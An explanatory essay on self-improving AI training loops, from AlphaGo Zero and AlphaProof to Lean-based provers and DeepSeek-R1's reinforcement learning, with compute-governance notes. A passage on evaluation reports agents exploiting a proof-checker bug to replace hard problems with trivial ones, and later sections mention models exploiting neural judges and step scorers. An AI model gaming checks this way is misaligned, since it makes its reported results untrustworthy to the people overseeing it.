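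Most of Forethought's essay concerns governance, and Ord's conclusions about it depend on where developers use the extra computation. If they use it to answer users, with 100 times as much per task, the chips that trained a new model could run only a hundredth as many copies of it on release. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give governments and researchers time to study them. Anyone who stole a model would still have to pay for the computation behind its long reasoning.

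This case would also undermine laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Ord offered a rule of thumb:

effective scale = powers of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten in extra reasoning

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations falls below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Using 10,000 times the usual reasoning raises the exponent of its effective scale to 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8, well above the threshold's 25. Ord warned that many current methods of amplification reach a plateau beyond which more reasoning doesn't help, although OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model without reaching one.

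If developers spend the computation inside the training loop instead, the main problem is secrecy. Ord observed that the European law requires oversight only when a company deploys a model, so a company could run many rounds of amplification and distillation without anyone outside knowing. The public would have no chance to get used to the intermediate models, so the released model would come as a greater shock. Ord proposed requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones. Disclosure would be useful even if the gains stopped after a few rounds, since outsiders would need the same information to find that out.

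### A better player or a better algorithm

AlphaGo Zero's fixed training program turned a random network into a superhuman Go player in three days. DeepMind's engineers had redesigned the program over about two years. Yudkowsky cited those two years as evidence of rapid progress, but people supplied the ideas for the redesign. AlphaGo Zero never altered its search rule, network design or loss function during a run.

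Genewein and colleagues draw the same distinction with terms from evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes the design of an AI system, including its code and chips. "Memetic" improvement works through data under a fixed design, much as people pass on knowledge in books. They classify AlphaZero as memetic because it learned from data it generated without changing its design. The design determines how capable a system could become with ideal data and how efficiently it turns computation into ability. They add a third kind of improvement, in which groups of AI systems divide up work, specialise, and reinvest the time they save.

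In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who proposed self-improving programs in his 1987 diploma thesis, similarly argues that a truly self-improving system would learn better learning algorithms. He notes that people invented the most widely used learning algorithms and fixed them in place. AlphaGo Zero doesn't qualify as self-improving by this standard, however good it became at Go.

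The difference affects what shape of progress to expect. Let x be a system's ability, starting at 1, and compare three invented rules for how much it grows per year:

fixed limit: 0.5 × (2 − x)

exponential: 0.5 × x

hyperbolic: 0.5 × x²

In one model of an amplification and distillation loop, ability approaches a limit set by the loop's design. In a second, ability grows by a constant percentage. In a third, the percentage rises with ability, as it might if better systems were also better at designing their successors.

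| Year (invented figures) | Fixed limit | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.53 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 1.9 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 20.00 |

The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at year 2. No real system could follow it that far, and Genewein and colleagues note that shortages usually turn such curves into an S shape long before then. In the second row, after a fifth of a year, the three results differ by less than 2%, so a small measurement error would prevent a forecaster from telling which rule applies.

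AlphaGo Zero's record cannot settle how language-model loops will behave, because it comes from a loop with a fixed design. Genewein and colleagues call the dynamics of recursive improvement "poorly understood" and suggest looking for scaling laws that would predict from early results when a loop will level off. They also list unanswered questions about distillation loops like AlphaZero's. Researchers do not yet have a general theory of how to divide computation between a larger model and a longer search, how often to distill, or when the loop degenerates, and they do not know how much depends on the quality of the verifier. A forecast for language models based on the Go result would require answers to these questions.

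Weak loops that improve the design already exist. Genewein and colleagues mention programs that tune training settings or search for better network designs. They also mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved chip circuits. People still take part in these loops. Full automation could speed them up greatly, but even a very fast digital researcher would have to wait for experiments to run and for factories to make chips.

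Their other main worry is evaluation, because static tests become less useful as systems improve and an automatic grader may miss behaviour that its designers never anticipated. They describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others. A formal proof should be one of the closest equivalents to a win at Go, but the bug made the checker's results unreliable.

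### Silver's bet on learning from experience

Gwern and Ord both start the loop from a language model trained on human text. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, is trying to start without one. He left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026). According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), the company had raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation by April, Europe's largest seed investment. It aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

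In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe its plan for a "superlearner" that learns everything from its own actions, without pre-training or imitation. They suggest that it could rediscover language and science before going beyond them. The company has published nothing to support this ambition.

The reasoning extends the lesson of AlphaGo Zero to all knowledge. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*. Such a supply runs out, whereas experience doesn't. A system that learns from people may also inherit the limits of their ideas. Genewein and colleagues imagine a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think such a model would be very unlikely to arrive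 at general relativity. To get beyond human concepts, a system might have to form its own from observation and test them against the world.

That is a reason to add experience, which doesn't require leaving out human knowledge. Doing without human games was only a small handicap in Go, but it left AlphaStar almost helpless. Three of Ineffable's new cofounders, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, worked on AlphaStar, so the company knows this problem well. The problem would be much larger for its superlearner, because random actions are even less likely to produce a useful scientific theory than a sensible way to build aircraft in StarCraft.

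The plan also depends on where the experience comes from. Ineffable has advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", which suggests that it plans to train its system largely in simulated worlds. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also wants AI to learn continually from its own experience, and has founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on this. But in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his cofounder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its understanding of the world. If they are right, Silver's system could master its simulated worlds and still be poorly prepared for the real one.

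FutureSearch forecasts that Ineffable's first public result will come around November 2027. It gives a 51% chance that the first headline result will come from games or simulated environments, a 15% chance that it will come from mathematics, and a 22% chance that there will be none by the end of 2028. A superhuman player of a new game would add little to what AlphaZero and MuZero have shown, because the game would again come with exact rules and a score. Learning to use language without human examples would be a much harder test of Silver's idea, because a system learning alone has nobody to talk to and no score to measure whether it has been understood.

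## AlphaProof: the loop in formal mathematics

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind project that David Silver advised before he left the company, ran AlphaZero's loop on a language model. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In July 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. AlphaProof resembles AlphaGo Zero more closely than reasoning models do, because it has a policy, a value estimate, a tree search and an exact test of success.

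### Lean as simulator and win signal

In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is a value of that type. Lean checks that a proposed proof has the type its theorem requires, much as many programming languages check that a value declared as a whole number is one. A small program called the kernel does this check, so a mathematician has to trust the kernel but not the person or software that wrote the proof.

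Writing out such values is laborious, so Lean users build them with tactics, which are commands that finish a goal or replace it with simpler ones. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open program modelled on AlphaProof and illustrates tactics with the theorem that if b = 0, then a − b = a. One tactic uses the assumption to replace b with 0, so the goal becomes a − 0 = a, which follows from a basic fact about subtraction. Another tactic splits the proof into two cases, b = 0 and b > 0, and the second case contradicts the assumption. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

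A search program can treat this as a game in which the open goals are the position and each tactic is a move. Lean computes the exact next position, or gives an error if the tactic doesn't apply. The program wins when no goals remain and the kernel accepts the proof. Lean therefore provides both a perfect simulator and an automatic win signal, but running tactics takes more computation than applying the rules of Go. It takes so much that Kripner and Straka ran Lean on dedicated servers.

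The win signal is reliable only if the kernel runs. NanoProof originally used an interface that skipped the kernel check on individual tactics, and its search found 12 false proofs that the interface accepted. Kripner and Straka then added a kernel check at each step and rechecked every finished proof outside the interface. If false proofs like these had gone into the training data, the loop would have trained the network to find more of them.

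### Searching over proof steps

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model combined with the AlphaZero algorithm. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the network has 30 billion parameters, but *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which tests a slightly updated version, reports 3 billion.

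According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof's network first trained on 300 billion tokens of text and then on 300,000 examples that paired a set of goals with the tactic used next. This makes it more like AlphaStar than AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves. A random move in Go is nearly always legal, but a random string of characters is almost never a valid tactic, so without this initial training nearly every branch of AlphaProof's search would end in an error.

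The network proposes tactics, which serve as the policy for a Monte Carlo tree search, and estimates how many steps remain, which serves as the value. The search differs from AlphaZero's in three ways, all of which Kripner and Straka adopted from AlphaProof.

A tactic is a piece of text that can contain almost any formula, so the network cannot give every possible tactic a probability, the way AlphaGo Zero's network could for the 362 moves in Go. The search instead samples a few tactics (six at a time in NanoProof) and discards those that Lean rejects. If it keeps returning to the same position, it samples more. Jang's objection to counting visits in language models matters less here, because tactics are short and often recur. NanoProof limits them to 24 tokens, and in one run the network proposed duplicate tactics at about a third of positions, which left fewer moves to choose from.

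A tactic can also split a goal into several, and the program must then prove all of them. It can search each one separately. The program receives a reward of −d for a finished proof, where d is the depth of the proof tree. If a tactic turns a goal s into the goals s₁ to sₙ, then

d(s) = 1 + the largest of d(s₁), …, d(sₙ)

Suppose one tactic splits a theorem into four cases, of which three take one step each and the fourth takes four. The proof uses eight tactics, but its depth is 1 + 4 = 5, so the reward is −5. A proof of the same theorem in seven steps without splitting would get −7. The reward therefore favours breaking a problem into independent parts.

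Finally, a prover has no opponent, so AlphaProof runs a single search from the original statement until it finds a complete proof or runs out of time. AlphaGo Zero had to commit to a move after 1,600 passes and start a new search from the next position.

### Millions of statements to prove

Self-play gives a Go program an endless supply of games, but a prover needs statements to prove, and people have written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. The model produced 80 million formal statements from about a million problems, according to *AI for Mathematics*.

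A bad translation does little harm at this stage. For example, the translator might omit "greater than 2" when turning "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" into Lean. The resulting statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can find this counterexample and still learn correct mathematics, although from a different problem.

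A component called the matchmaker chooses which statements to attempt. After a few initial tries, it gives less weight to statements that AlphaProof has proved several times in a row and to those it has never proved. AlphaProof therefore works mostly on statements at the edge of its ability, where, by Patel's argument, a pass-or-fail result carries the most information. AlphaStar's league also avoided easy opponents but gave the most weight to those the agent never beat. That would be wasteful here, because a statement that AlphaProof has never proved may be false or far too difficult.

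Each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data. In NanoProof, Kripner and Straka also remove unnecessary tactics and check with Lean that the shorter proof still works. In one run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step. A proof that x² + 49 equals (x + 7i)(x − 7i) went from 30 tactics to three. This applies Gwern's suggestion of cutting out dead ends before training, with the advantage that Lean can confirm that nothing essential was removed.

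AlphaGo Zero could learn as much from a lost game as from a won one, but AlphaProof learns much less from a failed search. When it finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the statement may be too hard or the search too short. DeepMind describes training only on the proofs that AlphaProof found.

According to Kripner and Straka, DeepMind reported using 100,000 TPU-days to translate the problems and 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning. It used more computation to produce training problems than to train on them. In Go, self-play had supplied the training material with no extra computation. The reinforcement learning alone used more than 40 times as many TPU-days as AlphaZero's chess run, on newer chips, and lasted weeks instead of hours.

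### Practising on variants of one problem

AlphaProof can also run its training loop on a single hard problem. It generates variations of the problem, tries to prove them, and trains on the proofs it finds. It then retries the original problem using the improved network, which gives better estimates of which steps to try. This repeats until AlphaProof finds a full proof or runs out of computation.

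Training on variants takes 500 TPU-days per problem, or 12,000 TPU-hours. Based on the figures in *Formal Conjectures*, an ordinary search with 16,000 passes takes about 0.8 TPU-hours, so the same compute could run about 15,000 such searches. Those searches would all use the same unchanged network, which might well make the same errors each time. Training on variants changes the network, so amplification on one problem includes its own rounds of distillation.

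DeepMind used this method at the 2024 IMO. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. DeepMind's entry scored 28 points out of 42, and AlphaProof earned 21 of them. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

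The comparison with human contestants is loose. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs took up to three days on some problems. People also translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a translation error would have meant solving the wrong problem.

AlphaProof had a third kind of help with questions that ask for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 2 asked for all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and the only such pair is (1, 1). Lean can check that claim but cannot generate it. Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread on the Lean forum, quotes the explanation from the *Nature* paper. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and the correct one was among them for every problem that needed one. AlphaProof then had to prove the correct candidate.

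According to Nature Asia (2025), the paper describes AlphaProof as more limited on difficult problems outside the competition style. Still, the 2024 result showed that a loop like AlphaZero's could work in a domain with unlimited possible moves and no opponent. The loop needed human text to start from and a huge stock of human problems to train on.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A mistranslation that is harmless in training can be serious when someone wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

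Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *h1* when they ran a prover on 236 formal statements listed as open in a public collection. Several of the results were short disproofs that exposed translation errors. One "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved two decades ago, because the formal version was missing a condition. The collection's maintainers have since corrected most of these statements.

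A person who reads the formal statement carefully can often catch such errors, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Proofs in ordinary language need much more checking. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind study of AI answers to problems posed by Paul Erdős, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct". Lean would have rejected the false proofs among the rest, but it would not have caught any solutions that correctly answered a misread question.

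### Conjectures that a model writes for itself

DeepMind's stock of problems was large but fixed. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, tried to remove this limit with the Self-play Theorem Prover, in which one language model takes two roles:

1. As conjecturer, it writes new statements in Lean.
2. As prover, it attempts each of them many times, and Lean checks the attempts.
3. The prover trains on the correct proofs, as in expert iteration.
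4. The conjecturer trains on those of its statements that the prover could only just prove.

Suppose the prover makes 32 attempts at each of three conjectures. It succeeds 30 times on the first, twice on the second and never on the third. The first is too easy to teach much. The third might be false, or too hard for the prover. The conjecturer trains on the second and learns to write others like it. As the prover improves, such statements become easy, and the conjecturer has to find harder ones.

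Dong and Ma generated 51.3 billion tokens during training in Lean. Their system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of translated problems, whereas the best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.1%. Because this comparison is between different systems, differences in the starting model or the amount of computation could account for part of the improvement. The system was much weaker on problems from the Putnam contest, where it solved 8 of 644 even with 3,200 attempts at each.

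The conjecturer is an imperfect replacement for an opponent. In Go self-play, each side benefits from finding the other's weaknesses and must deal with whatever its opponent finds. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that the conjecturer and prover cooperate instead. This arrangement doesn't require the conjectures to be varied or important. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics, even when the conjecturer is given diverse examples, and that training can become unstable because the problems keep changing.

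The theoretical work also addresses how far such a loop could reach. It treats two theorems as neighbours if every prover of a given type succeeds on them at similar rates. A prover that has mastered one theorem should then have some success on its neighbours, and training on those could bring their own neighbours within reach. If no chain of neighbours leads to an important theorem, the prover may never learn to prove it by practising on easier conjectures.

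Goedel-Prover deals with the shortage of problems differently, by translating more human-written problems into Lean. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes a series of provers, each of which trains on the proofs found by earlier ones and then attempts problems they could not solve. This is an amplification and distillation loop without tree search, and it depends on people to keep supplying problems.

### General models overtake the specialists

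By 2026 several systems could solve nearly all the Putnam problems that the Self-play Theorem Prover had failed to solve. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to use Lean as a tool, solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 contest. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent is built around general models and has no prover network of its own.

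Moalla and colleagues simplified this approach further in a system called h1. A general language model edits a Lean file, and Lean reports errors and unfinished goals after each edit. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the proof fails, the model writes a summary of what it has learned and tries again. h1 uses no tree search or specialised prover, and the model's weights do not change.

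With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems in one run each, which Moalla and colleagues describe as every solvable problem in the set. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO and proved eight statements that had been listed as open. Successful runs could be very long: h1 wrote more than a thousand of these summaries in one and took 95 hours in another.

They also tested h1 on 100 formal statements of research conjectures that mathematicians have resolved. AlphaProof and a newer DeepMind prover had been tested on the same statements.

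| System | Solved | Spending per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, tree search only | 50 | not given in dollars |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 | under $0.30 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64 | $4.89 |
| DeepMind's newer prover agent | 66 | up to $100 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66 | up to $25 |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 | under $9 |

The table slightly favors h1 because AlphaProof ran without its training on variants, the most powerful part of the system. The dollar figures also leave out the cost of training the general models, which used far more text and computation than training any Lean specialist. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether tree search with a small model could still compete given the same total computation.

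The leading provers no longer work much like AlphaGo Zero. Lean still provides exact feedback and checks the final proof, but written reasoning has replaced tree search. The model's skill comes from earlier training on many kinds of work, so a proof that h1 finds does not improve the next run unless someone trains a model on it.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Results on open problems came quickly in 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems in January, some of them minor and solvable with known methods. In a study of 700 Erdős problems published in February, DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four open ones on its own. On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with proofs in Lean.

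The largest single effort came in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a proof that it can, together with a version in Lean. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) put the number of AI agents at 10,000, and they needed 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

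According to OpenAI figures quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is two and a half times as many tokens as Dong and Ma generated in their whole training run in Lean. Willison estimated that the full effort, which included other famous problems and used 300 billion tokens, would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

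These figures are evidence that amplification can go much further than it did in AlphaProof. A large amount of computation on one problem produced a proof that mathematicians had sought for some 90 years. AlphaProof used Lean during the search to work out the result of every step, whereas OpenAI says the agents found their solution first and GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours formalizing it in Lean and checking it. The search therefore did not depend on a formal check of each step, but the final check was as strict as AlphaProof's.

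The agents also had some outside help. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, which gave it a reason to think the effort worthwhile. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent most of a year on related problems, using OpenAI's tools among others. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents saw their work. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The 88 hours cover only the final search, not the human and machine work that went into the model beforehand.

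They also do not measure a complete loop. The passages Willison quotes describe how the agents found and checked the proof, but do not mention training a later model on it. AlphaProof, by contrast, used every verified proof to train the network that would attempt the next problem. A developer could do something similar with the Navier–Stokes work by training a model only on the messages that led to the proof. But that would be one success, however large, whereas AlphaProof learned from attempts at millions of statements. Distillation would succeed only if the new model could solve other problems of similar difficulty with much less computation.

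## DeepSeek-R1: a reasoning model trained without tree search

AlphaProof could check every step of its work because it wrote proofs in Lean. Most reasoning models write in ordinary language, where a program can usually check only the final answer. The best documented of them is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's but abandoned it. It matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics by having a model attempt each question many times and rewarding the attempts that ended in the right answer.

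### STaR: learning from correct solutions

The basic loop is older than o1. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, took expert iteration as their inspiration and applied it to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). Each round had four steps:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a large collection.
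2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. Successful reasoning joins the training data with the hint removed.
4. Training fits the original GPT-J to everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

GPT-J at first added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. One round raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model scored 89.5% on sums of one to five digits. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, it reached 72.5%, nearly matching a model 30 times larger that had learned to answer directly. On school mathematics problems, it rose only from 3.1% to 10.1% in 36 rounds, and ten more rounds with hints brought it to just 10.7%.

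Zelikman and colleagues found that without hints the loop ends once the model stops solving new problems, because it learns nothing from failed attempts. Bad reasoning can also enter the training data when it happens to reach a correct answer. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Sampling more varied attempts made this problem worse, and the arithmetic model's written steps eventually became meaningless.

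Later researchers tried to make more use of the wrong solutions. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, which also trains a verifier on them and improved test accuracy by 4% to 17%. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR's method has another drawback, because training only for correct answers often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

### rStar-Math: four rounds with tree search

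STaR's only search was a single attempt and a hint. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to AlphaGo Zero. It trained two small language models, one to propose the next step of a solution and one to score partial solutions, and used both to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. Each step came with Python code, and the search dropped steps whose code failed to run. Both models then trained on the results and guided the next round.

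According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, the system worked through 747,000 problems in four rounds. It reached 90.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 53.3% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students.

Guan and colleagues say they did this without distilling from superior models. That is true of the later rounds, but the first round's training data came from a much larger DeepSeek model. Only one of the four models they improved went through all four rounds, and the other three trained on its solutions. rStar-Math is therefore good evidence that a loop with tree search can run for several rounds in mathematics, and weaker evidence that a small model can start one on its own.

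### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of how to reason and instructed it only to write some reasoning followed by an answer.

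The reward followed fixed rules. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. Programs had to pass a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses in the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to check them. It also avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

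These rules take little compute to apply but are less strict than the rules of Go. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

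A = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct, and all 16 have the right format. The format reward cancels out because every attempt received it. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, for each correct attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

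| Correct attempts out of 16 (invented figures) | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success among the attempts at a question and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the question provides no training signal.

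The full update adds two restraints. It maximises the average, over the group, of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · drift

Here ρ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The "clip" function keeps ρ between the two limits, so that one lucky attempt cannot change the model too much. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in a later run, so a correct attempt earns no extra credit once ρ passes 11. The drift term measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and refreshed the reference copy every 400 steps, so the term restrained sudden changes but let the model move a long way over the whole run.

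GRPO needs no value network, because the group's average reward shows how hard the question is for the current model. The older method it replaces uses a value network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this prediction is especially hard with long reasoning, since the model may later contradict or correct what it has written. But without a value network, the training signal is coarser than AlphaGo Zero's, because GRPO reinforces every token in a correct attempt equally, including the tokens in dead ends.

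### What the run produced

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are far above the average human contestant's. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

Responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Some of the late change came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum response length at step 8,200, when both the score and the average length jumped.

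According to its published settings, R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps of 512 attempts each), compared with 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The model wrote these attempts in about 650 batches of 8,192. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, so each cycle of writing a batch and training on it averaged 18 minutes, compared with 22 minutes per batch for AlphaGo Zero.

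The two loops thus ran at nearly the same pace, but from very different starting points. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, while R1-Zero began with a model that had been trained on a large share of the world's published mathematics and code and could already solve about one AIME problem in six. DeepSeek puts the cost of the R1-Zero run at $202,000 in rented hardware, excluding the training of the base model.

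The benefit also depended on how fast a computer could check the work. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because testing each attempt took too long. The finished R1 earned a rating of 2,029 in programming contests, compared with 1,134 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, R1 scored 49.2%, only modestly above V3's 42.0%.

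### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek had also tried to copy AlphaGo more closely. It prompted the model to divide its answers into marked reasoning steps and used Monte Carlo tree search with a value model to find good sequences of steps. It then trained the policy and the value model on the answers the search found and repeated the process.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why tree search did not scale. There were many more possible continuations than in a board game. DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore from each point, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and since it guided every step, a weak one kept the loop from improving.

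The first problem is the size of the search space. On a collection of 2024 contest problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. If only two choices were plausible at each token, there would be 2^8,793 possible traces, a number with more than 2,600 digits. For a 200-move game of Go with 362 choices per move, the number of possible sequences has 512 digits. Neither space could be searched in full, but AlphaGo Zero's search still worked because its value estimates let it ignore nearly all of the tree. The value model is therefore the more serious obstacle for reasoning. A Go position contains everything needed to judge it, whereas half a page of reasoning may look hopeless just before the model corrects its mistake.

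DeepSeek had similar problems when it tried to reward individual reasoning steps. In general reasoning, it was hard to define a step and to tell whether it was correct, and models learned to exploit the network that scored their steps.

DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not rule these methods out, and other results support this. rStar-Math searched over whole steps instead of tokens and used code to reject some of the bad ones. *CMCTS* (2025) restricts the search to a set of reasoning actions, and reports that a 7-billion-parameter model then outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one on several mathematics tests without further training. AlphaProof searched over short commands that Lean could check. In each case the designers made the domain more like a board game before searching it. The gain may not always come from the tree, though. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design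 for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites work in which a much simpler search did about as well when given enough computation.

### What does the work of search

During training, the 16 attempts and the checker serve the same function as tree search in AlphaGo Zero, and the model's written reasoning also serves that function within each attempt.

The written reasoning matters more when the model answers a question after training. GPT-4o did not have this kind of training, and taking the most common of 64 sampled answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the difference to GPT-4o's samples being independent, so that none can build on what another discovered or correct its mistakes. On the 2024 contest problems, 16 samples from GPT-4o used more tokens in total than one answer from R1 and still brought almost no improvement.

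R1 also adjusts its effort, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations for every move in training, even when the move was obvious. Its search rule also stayed fixed during a run, whereas training changes how R1 explores a problem, so the loop improves amplification along with the rest of the model. This is an advantage over AlphaGo Zero, although people still designed R1's training method.

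Sampling multiple answers can still help a model that reasons at length. R1 sometimes follows a wrong line of reasoning to the end, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single response. The model was also poor at ordinary writing and conversation. DeepSeek therefore used its output to help train a better model, R1, in stages.

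| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 | Programming contest rating | AlpacaEval (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | base model copies a few thousand tidied traces | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | base model copies about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
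| R1 | Dev3 with reinforcement learning on all kinds of task | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

To produce the tidied traces, DeepSeek kept R1-Zero outputs with correct answers and a readable format, then had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style. R1's reasoning therefore sounds human partly because of this editing, as DeepSeek points out.

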